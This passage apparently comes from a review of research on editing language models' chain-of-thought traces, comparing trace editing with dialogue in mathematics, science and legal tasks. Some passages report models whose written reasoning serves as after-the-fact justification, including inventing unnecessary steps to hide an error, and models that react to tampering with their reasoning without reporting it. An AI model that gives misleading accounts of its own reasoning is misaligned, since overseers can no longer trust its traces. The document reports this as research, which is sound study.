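Garcia mostly gave models a finished solution and asked for the answer, but a reasoning model that can keep writing after an error behaves quite differently.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that the models had already solved. At five points in each trace, from 10% to 90% of the way through, they made one of seven changes. Some were errors, such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. Others were noise, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia, or harmless changes, such as a paraphrase. They deleted everything after the change and had the model finish the trace eight times.

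In most conditions, the models still solved nearly all problems in at least five of the eight attempts. The smallest model recovered least well, and early changes did more damage than late ones. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five successive wrong steps, with some of their own reasoning between them.

Both studies included DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. In Garcia's test, it gave the wrong answer stated in the closing line 98% of the time. In the test by von Recum and colleagues, it usually recovered from a planted error. The two tests used different problems, but Garcia also left a conclusion for the model to repeat, while von Recum and colleagues removed the later steps and let the model continue reasoning. This again favours cutting the trace after a correction, although a model that continues reasoning can also return to its old answer.

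Recovery often began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right." In unaltered traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after most changes and returned to normal within about five sentences.

Paraphrasing was the exception, and it did the most consistent damage to accuracy. A second model rewrote the trace up to that point, keeping its content but removing much of the hesitation. The reasoning models then continued in the same confident style. Only about 8% of their later sentences expressed doubt, and seven of the nine models wrote shorter traces than before. A lawyer who tidies up a trace while correcting it could do the same harm, even if every sentence is true. Changing only the faulty step carries less of this risk.

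In experiments at Brown University, Kang and colleagues changed a digit in one step of traces in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b adds two three-digit numbers. If the model relies on the written figures, its next figure should reflect the change. On average, it did only 39.3% of the time.

They next let the model finish the trace and labelled 60 of the results by hand:

- In 73.3% of cases, the model pointed out the error and corrected it.
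- In 13.3%, it continued with the wrong figures and then gave the right total without explanation.
- In 10%, it added an unnecessary step that made the error look intentional and led back to the right total.
- In only 3.3% did it carry the error through to a wrong answer.

When the model gave the right total without explanation, or reached it through an invented step, the trace was a justification for an answer the model had produced some other way. Open corrections are harder to interpret, because the model may have checked the sum and found the mistake, or it may already have had the total and worked back to the step that didn't fit.

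The next experiment suggests that altering a model's reasoning changes how much the model relies on it. Kang and colleagues recorded attention patterns, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token, from 20 unaltered addition problems. They then forced the model to use those patterns while it read an altered trace. For the step they examined, the altered figure carried through 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when the model could adjust its attention freely. When they imposed patterns recorded from altered problems, the rate was 14.7%, so the forcing alone did not explain the rise.

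The model seems to rely on a step until someone tampers with it, and then to draw on other parts of the text. If so, a planted error would make the trace look less important than it normally is. Kang and colleagues inserted only false figures, so it is unknown whether a correction has the same effect. A true statement might cause no such shift, but a model might discount one like "the agreement forbids adding back one-off costs" because it goes against common practice.

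Models rarely report changes to their reasoning. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four large open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.2. They altered half of the traces and asked the models which ones had changed. Without a warning that changes were possible, the models did no better than chance. With a warning they did slightly better, but on two of the three question sets they usually missed even the removal of the second half of a trace. When told that someone had deleted or paraphrased one step, they identified it in only a few per cent of cases.

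A model can react to a change without mentioning it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word while the model was still writing. This is much cruder than an expert's edit, and it changed the visible answer rather than the trace. All 19 models became less certain of the words that followed, but they mentioned the replacement in fewer than 0.1% of replies. An expert therefore can't count on a model to say that it is disregarding a correction, and has to read what the model writes next and check the answer to find out.

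### From planted errors to real corrections

Most of these experiments began with answers that were already right. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes this as standard practice, used to separate the quality of the reasoning from inability to do the task. The experiments therefore measure something closer to the harm rate of bad edits, and they provide no direct evidence about the repair rate, which concerns wrong answers.

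When a model recovers from a planted error, it returns to an answer that is both correct and its own original answer. The model may have checked the planted step and found it false, in which case a true correction should pass the same check. Or it may tend to return to its first answer whatever the reasoning trace contains, in which case it would also undo a good correction. Both explanations predict the same result when the first answer was right, so researchers have to insert true statements into traces that went wrong to tell them apart.

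Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a small experiment of this kind in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*. They asked DeepSeek-R1 about RFCs, the technical documents that define internet standards, and selected 40 traces containing false claims. OpenAI's o3 used reference material to find the first false claim in each trace, and people checked its choice. o3 then wrote a correction in the style of the trace, using phrases such as "Hmm...". Lu and colleagues inserted the correction before, at or after the false claim, deleted the text that followed and had a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 continue from there. Two human reviewers judged each result, and a third settled disagreements.

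The model accepted 71.83% of the corrections, but its false answer became right in only 22.5% of the cases. In one case Lu and colleagues describe, the model accepted the correction and dropped a false claim that had followed from the original error, but another error remained and the answer was still wrong. In another, it rejected the correction and introduced a new false claim while reasoning around it. In a successful case, the model reasoned soundly from the correction, then found and fixed a second error by itself.

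One of their examples suggests why accepting a correction is often not enough. The model was asked which earlier document RFC 3866 had replaced. It misremembered RFC 3866, which concerns language tags in directory services, as a standard for email headers, and concluded that it had replaced nothing. Correcting the subject would remove the first error, but the model would still need to know which document came before it. If it doesn't, it is likely to make something up. The loan correction is more helpful because it supplies the one missing fact and leaves only arithmetic.

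Corrections near the start of the false reasoning had more effect than later ones. Corrections also worked better on questions containing false statements than on straightforward questions about facts the model had failed to learn. This is surprising, because editing the trace leaves the false statements in the question. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model was less confident of those claims and so dropped them more easily.

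The 22.5% repair rate is hard to compare with others. Lu and colleagues chose questions that the original model had answered wrongly at least four times out of five, so a plain retry might have repaired up to about a fifth of them, and they report no retry for comparison. The model that continued the traces was also much smaller than the one that started them, which may have lowered the repair rate. The exact figure deserves little weight because it comes from only 40 faulty traces, all on one technical subject. But the model accepted corrections far more often than it reached the right answer, so an expert who sees it adopt a correction still has to check the steps that follow.

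## Tests with simulated experts on problems with known answers

To learn how often a true correction repairs a wrong answer, researchers need many wrong answers and a reliable way to grade the revised answers. Mathematics, science and logic problems provide both because they come with answer keys. In most of the tests below, the editor is a simulated expert with access to the key, so the tests leave out the hardest part of the analyst's job, noticing that "complies" is wrong.

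### Correcting GPT-3 by hand

The idea began with *Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought* (Cai, Chang and Han, 2023), which introduced the Manual Correction System. In this system, people corrected the written reasoning of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Cai, Chang and Han tested it on twelve sets of problems, eight of them arithmetic and the rest common-sense questions and simple puzzles about letters and coin flips.

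Checking every solution takes a long time, so the system picks out the doubtful ones. GPT-3 solves each problem five times, and the system scores how much its answers disagree:

disagreement = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of the five solutions that end in answer a. With natural logarithms, the score is 0 if all five agree and about 1.6 if all five differ. People look only at the 40% of problems with the highest scores. For each one, they change, add or delete a step in the most probable solution, and GPT-3 answers again from the corrected version.

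Disagreement among a model's answers was a useful sign of error. On GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-3 was right 93% of the time when its five answers agreed and 48% of the time when they didn't. An analyst without an answer key could use disagreement to decide which traces to read, but would miss consistent errors, because a model that makes the same mistake all five times, such as adding back the one-off cost, gets a disagreement score of 0.

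The corrections themselves achieved less, raising accuracy by an average of 4.68 points on the arithmetic sets and from 56.5% to 61.6% on GSM8K. Even when people checked every GSM8K solution, accuracy reached only 63.8%, which means they fixed about one wrong answer in six.

Cai and colleagues write that correcting individual steps fixes most faulty solutions, but by their own counts this was true on only three of the twelve sets. On GSM8K, they judged that 478 of 568 wrong solutions could not be repaired this way, for example because the model had misread the question or chosen the wrong formula. The method worked much better on small mistakes. When the task was to join the last letters of several words, accuracy rose from 49.2% to 75.4%.

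Some repairs also gave the model the final answer. In one example, GPT-3 added 3 hundreds, 8 tens and 3 ones and got 303. The editor changed this to 383, and the model only had to repeat it. On one arithmetic set, people working without the model scored 93.2%, slightly better than the 92.5% that GPT-3 reached with manual correction. But the system was faster. It took about 17 seconds per problem, averaged over corrected and uncorrected problems, while a person working alone took 60 seconds.

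Voting, which takes the most common of GPT-3's five answers, requires no editor. It beat manual correction on five of the twelve sets, including both common-sense ones. Voting helped most when the model had misread the question, and people were better at fixing calculations, so combining the two worked well.

### Edit, prune and continue

Choi and colleagues replaced the human editor with software, which let them run nine rounds of correction on hundreds of problems. On most problems, their simulated expert, GPT-5-mini, identified the earliest serious error in a response and suggested a fix, and software masked any part of this feedback that revealed the answer. The tested model either received the feedback as a message or continued from a version of its response that GPT-5-mini had corrected and pruned.

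In one of their examples, as in the loan case, the model needed only one fact corrected. An investor puts $10,000 into a deposit at 4% a year for six months, then moves the money to one at 5% for another six months. Both pay interest twice a year. The model treated the first six months as three interest periods. The editor changed this to "The number of periods is 1" and deleted the rest, and the model correctly calculated $10,200 and then $10,455.

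They used five benchmarks:

- **MATH-hard:** 500 mathematics problems from the highest difficulty level.
- **MMLU-pro:** 493 exam questions from a range of subjects.
- **GPQA:** 126 graduate-level science questions.
- **LiveCodeBench:** programming tasks, marked by running the code.
- **ZebraLogic:** 573 puzzles in which clues determine who lives in each house, what they drink and so on.

MMLU-pro and GPQA are normally multiple-choice, but these tests left out the options so the models couldn't guess from them. Editing beat dialogue on all five benchmarks with each of the three small models (4 to 8 billion parameters).

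The table shows the percentage of problems solved after nine rounds on two of the benchmarks. It includes the localized variant, in which the model receives the edited text as a new message below the full conversation.

| Benchmark and model | First answer | Dialogue | Localized | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Gemma-3-4B | 5.6 | 27.0 | 51.6 | 53.2 |
| GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 69.0 |
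| MATH-hard, Gemma-3-4B | 49.2 | 82.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| MATH-hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.8 |

For Gemma on GPQA, nearly all of editing's advantage over dialogue came from locating the faulty sentence and writing the correction into it. Also removing the old conversation added only two correct answers out of 126. For Qwen on MATH-hard, locating and correcting the faulty sentence did no better than dialogue, and the whole gain came from removing the old conversation.

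The last two columns are also relevant to Sahnan and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that an error left in the context always carries a penalty. Here, leaving the old conversation in place lowered scores by between 1.6 and 7.9 points. Some of that drop may have a different cause, because the localized variant also presents the edited text as the user's words instead of the model's own.

In another test, the feedback identified the faulty part of the response but did not explain how to fix it. Gemma then reached only 15.1% on GPQA with editing and 11.1% with dialogue. Most of the rise to 53.2% therefore depended on the content of the corrections, which a stronger model with access to the answer had written.

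Results on the 2026 AIME, a school mathematics competition, suggest the same. Qwen solved 2 of the 30 problems at first, 4 after dialogue and 16 after editing. The masking removes explicit statements of the answer, but a correction can still supply the key formula. A model that solved only 2 problems alone probably needed a lot of that help.

Choi and colleagues also tested models with 27 and 70 billion parameters over four rounds. Editing still led in nearly every comparison, but by only 1.4 to 2.2 points on MATH-hard and 2.4 to 7.1 on GPQA. On ZebraLogic, the 70-billion-parameter model did slightly better with dialogue when each round supplied only two corrections. Choi and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps mainly to high scores that left little room for improvement. That can't explain the smaller gap on GPQA, where both models still got over 40% of the questions wrong. They also suggest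 that larger models follow instructions better and so get more out of dialogue, which fits the results better.

### Why corrections get lost in conversation

ZebraLogic shows what happens to a correction after the model receives it. Each puzzle is a grid, and a logic solver supplies exact feedback such as "the name of House 1 is Eric, not Alice", for up to four cells per round. Choi and colleagues compare each grid with the previous one using three measures:

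- **Kept correct content** is the share of previously correct cells that are still correct.
- **Accepted feedback** is the share of the cells named in the feedback that are now correct.
- **Further correction** is the share of the other wrong cells that are now correct.

Suppose a grid has 10 correct cells and 10 wrong ones, and the feedback names 4 of the wrong ones. The model's next grid might keep 9 of the correct cells (a score of 90%), fix 3 of the 4 named cells (75%) and fix 1 of the other 6 wrong cells (17%).

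With dialogue, the models kept more than 90% of their correct cells throughout. But they accepted less of the feedback as the conversation went on, and further correction eventually fell below 10%. Further correction was higher with editing than with dialogue in every round, and the models accepted more of the feedback in the later rounds. But they sometimes overwrote a correction when they came back to the same cell. The two larger models also generally kept less correct content with editing than with dialogue.

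To isolate the effect of the conversation history, Choi and colleagues regenerated each reply from only the problem, the latest response and the latest feedback. The full history helped the models keep what was already right, but Gemma and Llama made fewer further corrections when they had it. Its effect on accepted feedback varied by model.

Choi and colleagues suspect that the models were copying, though they did not look inside the models to check. Language models contain components that find an earlier passage resembling the current one and repeat what came next. In the loan case, copying would help the model keep the correct net debt of 480, but also the incorrect ratio of 3.43.

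Shortening the conversation doesn't solve the problem. In another method, the model received only its latest response and the three most recent pieces of feedback, then rewrote the whole answer. Qwen reached 77.4% on MATH-hard this way, compared with 86.2% for ordinary dialogue and 92.8% for editing. The model's context still contained the latest faulty response, and rewriting everything created new chances for mistakes.

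Zhou and colleagues offer a formal argument for their view that an edited trace should not look too much like the original. They start from a basic property of language models:

p(rest | question, opening) = p(rest | question followed by opening)

A model given the opening of its own answer is as likely to continue in any particular way as it was when it first wrote that opening. This holds only if the opening is unchanged, and it can't show how much a new line 4 would alter the text that follows. Choi and colleagues kept the text before the edit word for word, and their models still improved.

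### Rewording the trace around the edit

Zhou and colleagues' system, Deep Interaction, cuts and rewords the edited trace before sending it as a new prompt. In one example, a 10-newton weight and a 6-newton weight hang from the string that connects them. The model wrongly assumed that neither was accelerating. The user added that the heavier weight pulls the lighter one along, that they have the same acceleration, and that the net force of 4 newtons divides between them according to their mass. After the system reworded this, the model solved the problem on its first try. The user had supplied both the net force and the way to divide it, although Zhou and colleagues describe this as a correction without computational hints.

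The main test used STEM20K, the paper's own collection of 20,000 difficult questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. A simulated expert compared each response with a reference solution and wrote the corrections. Qwen-VL-Max answered 54.2% of the questions correctly on its first attempt. One round of correction raised this to 74.9% with editing and 65.2% with dialogue, so editing fixed 45% of the initial failures and dialogue fixed 24%. After four rounds, accuracy reached 86.7% with editing and 80.4% with dialogue.

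In a variant called expert mode, professional users could do part of the calculation themselves. The pass rate after one round was 82.4%, 7.5 points higher than with ordinary editing. This gain may come as much from the users' own calculations as from better reasoning by the model.

The rewording seems to matter at least as much as the editing. Zhou and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and tested it on Gaokao-MM, a set of Chinese university entrance questions with images. The correction rate for targeted steps fell by 11% when they replaced editing with three rounds of conversation history. It fell by 18% without the model that condenses the edited trace, and by 23% without the software that highlights, masks and deletes text. A law firm that built only the editing window would probably benefit less than one that built the full system.

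Rewording can also distort the correction. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to check 617 reworded traces, and it flagged 79 that no longer matched what the user had meant. The targeted step was correct in 89.0% of the faithful cases and in a surprisingly high 69.6% of the distorted ones. Part of the correction may have survived the distortion, but the model may also have got many of these steps right because it had another try.

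A corrected trace can also help with later questions. When Zhou and colleagues changed the numbers in a question, the model was right 58.8% of the time with the corrected trace as a guide, compared with 27.2% with the old dialogue. This could help an analyst who has many similar loan agreements to check, although more than 40% of the answers were still wrong with the corrected trace.

### How well software stands in for an expert

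A simulated expert knows more than a real one but can be worse at editing. Choi and colleagues used another model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to check the edits made to Gemma's MATH-hard solutions. It classified only 40.6% of them as appropriate. Another 33.4% addressed only part of the feedback, and 18.2% deleted sound reasoning along with the error. On ZebraLogic, it classified 53.9% as appropriate, and the most common fault was leaving in text that depended on the error.

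Choi and colleagues argue that human experts would edit more cleanly, so their results may understate the benefits. This is a fair point about the editing itself, because if editing beats dialogue even when most of the edits are flawed, a careful lawyer might do better. But the lawyer would also have to find the error without an answer key, and the experiment doesn't show how often lawyers would succeed. The simulated experts' knowledge of the answers and their poor editing bias the results in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

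Zhou and colleagues compared their simulated expert directly with people. They took 200 of the hardest problems that the model had failed and had students from leading universities correct it. The students had solved more by the end of every round:

| Problems solved by the end of | Simulated expert | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Round 2 | 50 | 58 |
| Round 3 | 100 | 112 |
| Round 4 | 150 | 172 |

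Zhou and colleagues conclude that the software is a reliable substitute. It didn't outperform the students, so there is no sign here that it exaggerates what people can achieve. But similar totals don't prove that the software and the students solved the same problems or made the same corrections. The software's round numbers are also odd. Zhou and colleagues may have chosen the problems by the round in which the software solved them, which would have fixed its totals before the comparison began.

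The software was good at marking answers. Zhou and colleagues checked 400 STEM20K questions by hand and found 189 errors, 177 of which the software had caught. But checking an answer against a reference solution is much easier than explaining what went wrong.

In one of their published dialogues, the feedback led the model to the right answer through a false rule. The question compares two power sources using graphs of voltage against current, in which a steeper line means a higher internal resistance. The model misread which line was steeper and chose the wrong option. The feedback then stated that a steeper line means a lower resistance. The model applied this rule to the misread graph and reached the correct option because the two errors cancelled out. Scoring only the final answer would count this as a successful correction.

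Zhou and colleagues warn that editing carries a similar risk. Because the model follows edits closely, it may also follow a wrong one and build a convincing argument around it. Suppose the loan agreement allowed the add-back, but the analyst misremembered and wrote that it didn't. The model would then calculate a ratio of 4.0 and wrongly report a breach, even though every later line followed logically from the edit. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. Such mistakes should be rarer with a simulated expert that has the reference solution than with a person working from memory.

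### Tests with people at the keyboard

Choi and colleagues also ran a study with 15 people who had each written at least one academic paper in English. The participants chose papers they knew well, had Gemma-3-27B summarise parts of them and then improved the summaries. They used dialogue, editing and a mixture of the two, in varying order, during a 90-minute session. They edited finished summaries rather than a reasoning trace.

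Participants rated editing better than dialogue on all five questions, which covered satisfaction with the result, how well the model took in feedback, whether it preserved good passages, whether it improved other parts and how tiring the work was. The biggest difference was in fatigue. Participants complained that during dialogue the model repeated mistakes and undid changes they had already accepted, so they had to reread the entire summary each time.

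The mixed method got the highest ratings. Participants typically used dialogue to reorganise the summary and then edited the details. Some found editing unhelpful when they knew a passage was wrong but not how to fix it, which is when an expert most needs the model's help. Choi and colleagues did not score the summaries for accuracy, so the ratings show which method people preferred but not which produced fewer errors.

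Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues (2025), in *Vis-CoT*, measured accuracy with human editors. They recruited 24 people with computing backgrounds from a local university, none of them experts in prompting language models, and randomly assigned them to Vis-CoT or to a comparison group. Vis-CoT displays the model's reasoning as a diagram of connected steps. Users can flag a step, prune it or add a new one from which the model continues. They tested Llama-2-70B, released in 2023.

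The participants probably knew or could work out many of the answers. The problems were school arithmetic from GSM8K, yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and 100 planning tasks such as scheduling a conference. Pather and colleagues do not say whether anyone had an answer key. In the comparison group, users could read the reasoning but could only accept the answer or have the model start again.

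Accuracy on the planning tasks was 68% in the comparison group and 92% with Vis-CoT, the 24-point gain that Pather and colleagues highlight. On GSM8K, accuracy was 74.8% in the comparison group and 91.7% with Vis-CoT. The comparison is better than most in one respect, because the comparison group could also retry. But no group solved the problems without the model. Cai and colleagues found that people working alone got 93.2% on a similar arithmetic set, so Vis-CoT users may have done no better than they would have alone.

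In Pather and colleagues' example, the model counts 98 legs on a farm, then adds two for the farmer. The user deletes the last two steps and accepts 98. The model does no further reasoning, so the correct answer comes from the user's judgement about when to stop.

The 24-point gain is weak evidence until someone repeats the experiment. Pather and colleagues say they used the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems and that users took an average of 285 seconds per task. At that rate, GSM8K alone would take about 104 hours, or nearly nine hours each for a group of 12. They do not report the size of the groups, how many problems each person attempted or any test of statistical significance. Their reference list also gives the wrong authors for several well-known papers.

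Participants gave Vis-CoT 88.2 out of 100 for usability, compared with 65.5 for the plain version, and rated their trust in its answers at 4.6 out of 5, compared with 2.8. Many participants had checked or partly written the reasoning themselves, which would make an answer feel more trustworthy whether or not it was right.

### How much of the gain comes from editing

The main results with simulated experts count a problem as solved if the model answers correctly in any round. Choi and colleagues report cumulative accuracy on MATH-hard and GPQA, so a problem still counts as solved if the model later switches to a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues likewise stop once the answer is right. They also ran each test twice and counted a question as passed if either run succeeded, so a method with a 50% chance of solving a question in each run would pass it 75% of the time.

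Without an answer key, real experts can't know to stop at the first correct answer, so the accuracy measured in these tests is an upper limit on their accuracy. The tests also can't measure the harm rate.

After a single round, which is closer to how a busy expert would work, editing often had only a small advantage over dialogue. On GPQA, Gemma-3-4B reached 11.9% after one edit and 9.5% after one message, while the 27-billion-parameter Gemma reached 34.9% and 34.1%. The main exception is editing's lead of almost 10 points on STEM20K, but that lead includes the benefit of all the rewording.

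Neither team compared editing with a plain retry. This matters less for the comparison with dialogue, because both methods gave the model the same number of attempts. But dialogue can be easy to beat, as it was for the small models in Verma's programming tests. A retry alone is very unlikely to have raised Gemma's score from 5.6% to 53.2% on GPQA, but it might explain a fair part of the first-round improvement on STEM20K.

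All of the tested models are also old by late 2026, and the results conflict on how model size affects the benefit. In Choi and colleagues' tests, editing's lead over dialogue was generally smaller with larger models. Zhou and colleagues found the reverse with three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on Gaokao-MM. The lead after one round grew from 1.2 points with 7 billion parameters to 4.2 points with 72 billion, perhaps because the smallest model couldn't use the corrections. Neither pattern necessarily holds for current reasoning models, which write much longer traces and, as von Recum and colleagues found, often return to their original answer after someone changes their reasoning.

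## Legal tests: supplying expert reasoning and correcting faulty steps

Legal questions are harder to mark than school arithmetic, because lawyers can disagree about the answer and the argument matters as well as the result. Researchers mostly avoid this problem by using bar exams, which have answer keys, or decided cases, where they treat the court's judgment as the key. In the tests below, legal academics and courts supplied the expertise. Most of the researchers gave the model this expertise before it answered. Only one team built a system to find and correct faulty steps as the model wrote them.

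### How lawyers divide an analysis

Law students learn to set out an analysis in five parts, known as FIRAC. For the loan agreement, they are:

- **Facts:** net debt is 480, and reported earnings are 120 after a one-off cost of 20.
- **Issue:** does the borrower comply with the covenant?
- **Rule:** net debt may not exceed 3.5 times earnings, and the borrower may not add one-off costs back to earnings.
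- **Application:** 480 divided by 120 is 4.0, which is above the cap.
- **Conclusion:** the borrower is in breach.

The mistake in the model's trace became visible only in the application, but a gap in the rule caused it. An expert who thinks in these five parts can look for the cause in the part before the one where the mistake appears.

An analyst can also check each part against its own source, comparing the facts with the accounts and the rule with the contract before looking at any arithmetic. Because each part depends on the ones before it, an analyst who finds an error can tell how much to delete. If the rule is wrong, the application and conclusion have to be deleted too, but the facts can usually stay.

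Real legal reasoning is longer and less tidy. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models*, broke 1,389 Chinese insider-trading decisions into steps using a four-part version without the facts, averaging 43 steps per decision. An editor who checks every written step can still miss an issue that the model never raised. Lee, On and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, therefore scored traces on both correctness and how many of a case's issues they covered, and found that weakness in either seriously affected models' legal reasoning.

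### Adding expert reasoning one stage at a time

Calais, Santos and colleagues, in *Monotonic Scaffolding as a Diagnostic Lens for Legal Reasoning in LLMs*, used the five parts to measure how much expert help a model needs. They took 3,123 multiple-choice questions from the exam that Brazilian law graduates must pass to practise. On an exam-preparation website, they found law professors' explanations of why one option in each question was right and the other three were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted each explanation into the five parts, with instructions to add nothing of its own.

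They then tested 17 models on the questions, adding one part of the explanation at a time. Between the issue and the rule, they inserted a stage that gave only the name of the relevant law, to see whether the models could recall its content. The table shows the percentage of questions that each of six models answered correctly as the explanation grew.

| Model | No expert text | Facts and issue | Name of law | Rule | Application | Conclusion |
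|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 95 | 94 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 87 | 87 | 89 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 61 | 66 | 67 | 88 | 97 | 98 |
| Jurema-7B | 59 | 63 | 59 | 70 | 87 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49 | 51 | 51 | 66 | 76 | 74 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 44 | 50 | 48 | 69 | 77 | 85 |

GPT-5.2 gained little because it already scored near the maximum, although adding the text of the rule removed most of its few errors. The weaker models barely improved when given the facts, the issue and the name of the law. Their scores jumped when the text of the rule was added, and again with an explanation of how it applied.

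These exams and their answers are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The GPT-5 models have much wider confidence intervals than other models with similar scores, which suggests that Calais and colleagues tested them on far fewer questions.

The most useful part of the explanation depended on the area of law. In electoral law, the rule raised average accuracy across the models from 53% to 83%, and adding the application brought no further gain. In criminal law, the rule raised accuracy from 54% to 65%, and adding the application raised it to 82%. An expert correcting a criminal-law trace would therefore probably have to explain how the provision applies as well as quote it.

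Naming the law sometimes reduced accuracy, which fell from 63% to 59% for Jurema-7B, a small model fine-tuned on Brazilian law. In one question, a contract imposed a daily penalty for late performance. Given the correct reference, Jurema-7B treated the penalty as a court-imposed fine and concluded that a judge could not reduce it, although the Civil Code lets judges reduce excessive penalties. A lawyer who adds only "see clause 14.2" to a trace takes a similar risk, because the model may fill in the clause's content from memory. Pasting in the text is safer.

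The smallest models made errors even when they were given the conclusion. Calais and colleagues write that Gemma-3-4B reached only 82% at the last stage, though their chart shows 85%, and Qwen2.5-7B did worse still. At that stage, the models only had to match the stated conclusion to one of four options. Some weak models can evidently receive a complete and correct legal analysis and still choose the wrong answer.

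### Measuring help needed and correctness lost

Calais and colleagues number the stages from 0, where the model gets no expert text, to 6, where it gets the conclusion. They define two measures for each model and question:

- **Errors-to-Success** is the number of the first stage at which the model answers correctly. A score of 0 means that it needed no help.
- **Success-to-Errors** is the number of stages from that first right answer to the next wrong one. A score of 0 means that the model never lost the right answer.

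Suppose a model is wrong at stage 0, right at stages 1 to 3, wrong at stage 4 and right again after that. Its Errors-to-Success score is 1, and its Success-to-Errors score is 3. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning averaged 0.13 on Errors-to-Success, while Qwen2.5-7B averaged 1.93.

Calais and colleagues treat lower scores on the second measure as a sign of greater stability, but a model that loses the right answer immediately scores 1, while one that keeps it for three stages scores 3. The averages therefore mix up how often models lost a right answer with how long they kept it.

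Their third measure, stable accuracy, is easier to interpret. It counts a question as correct only if the model answers correctly at every stage, and mid-sized models scored up to 30 points lower under it. Random slips account for some of this drop, since a model has more chances to fail when it answers the same question several times. But chance doesn't explain all of it, because right answers still turned wrong when Calais and colleagues took a majority vote over three runs. Correct legal text, like an accurate edit, can apparently make right answers wrong as well as correct wrong ones.

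This experiment resembles expert editing, but no one edited a model's own trace. The prompt contained a form with fields for the five parts, some already filled in from the professors' explanations. The model had to keep those unchanged, fill in the rest and choose an option. It never had to replace a faulty step of its own, so the results can't show whether it would have used the same rule if given it as a correction.

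The professors also knew the answers. They cited a rule because it decided the question, and in explaining how it applied, they argued for the right option. Much of the improvement at these two stages may come from telling the model which law matters and which answer it supports.

### Telling a model how to reason

Experts can also describe how a lawyer would approach a type of case and leave the analysis to the model. This is much less work than correcting each reasoning trace, because the same instructions can apply to hundreds of cases.

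Yu and colleagues tried this on their insider-trading decisions. Legal experts wrote a sequence for the model to follow: how the inside information arose, who knew it, what they traded, what they gained, which law applies and what the penalty should be. DeepSeek-R1 graded the reasoning for logical coherence from 0 to 100.

The effect depended heavily on the type of model. All four models specialised in law improved, as did most general models, with GPT-4o rising from 68 to 89. But five of the seven reasoning models got worse, including QwQ-32B, which fell from 94 to 60, and DeepSeek-R1, which fell from 95 to 63. Yu and colleagues say that human-designed prompts can yield "diminishing returns", but that phrase understates these two losses of more than 30 points.

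Legal experts who examined the outputs blamed a clash between the prescribed sequence and the models' own way of reasoning. The traces looked better organised, but the models misapplied provisions and invented parts of the analysis. The models did better when asked to plan their own sequence first than when given the experts' sequence. The experts' sequence may also have been too rigid, since it moves from illegal gains to a penalty with no step for finding that nobody broke the law.

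These scores measure the quality of the reasoning, not whether the models reached the right verdict. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) also measured verdicts in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* They asked seven models, counting two settings of GPT-5 separately, to predict 13 European Court of Human Rights decisions on freedom of assembly. Given only a description of the case, the models were right about 73% of the time.

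Adding the Court's four-stage framework and the questions to ask at each stage raised accuracy by 2 points, which was not statistically significant. Retrieving relevant passages or principles from the Court's own guide raised it by 7 to 23 points, depending on the method. It seems the models could already structure the analysis but lacked some of its legal content. The bar exam results suggest the same, since scores jumped when the models received the text of the rule.

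The 23-point gain should be treated with some caution. In the method that produced it, GPT-5 first turned the retrieved material into an outline for the other models, and some of the decisions may have been in GPT-5's training data. With only 13 cases, changing one prediction can also move a model's score by almost 8 points.

### Correcting steps automatically

*LegalReasoner* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to expert correction. The system uses one fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.1-70B to reason about a case and another to check each step. It identifies the points in dispute, works through them, and then predicts whether the court accepted or rejected the plaintiff's claim.

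To train the checker, Shi and colleagues scored example steps from 0 to 1 in three ways:

- **Correctness** is whether the step fits the facts and follows legal logic.
- **Progressiveness** is whether it moves the argument towards a judgment.
- **Potential** is the share of sampled continuations from that step that reach the court's actual decision.

GPT-4 gave the first two scores by comparing the step with the court's reasoning and judgment. The step's overall score was the lowest of the three, and anything below 0.5 counted as an error. A step with scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.33 would fail because only a third of its continuations reached the right decision. Using the lowest score also identifies false steps that happen to lead to the right outcome, which scoring potential alone would miss.

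When the system works on a new case, the checker must estimate a step's quality without seeing the judgment. This makes it more like a real expert than the simulated experts in the mathematics tests, which usually had the answer. On 160 steps that Shi and colleagues labelled by hand, the checker assessed 85.7% correctly.

When the checker rejects a step, the system classifies the error as one of eight types and applies the matching remedy. Legal experts helped define the error types and the remedies. The last column shows how many points of accuracy the system lost on Hong Kong cases when Shi and colleagues removed each remedy.

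| Error | Remedy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Misapplied legal principle | Retrieve the relevant provisions and precedents | 3.12 |
| Key dispute left out | List every dispute and check that the reasoning covers it | 1.95 |
| Biased sentence | Compare with similar cases and sentencing guidelines | 1.51 |
| Reasoning that doesn't fit the facts | Trace the step back to the case facts | 1.44 |
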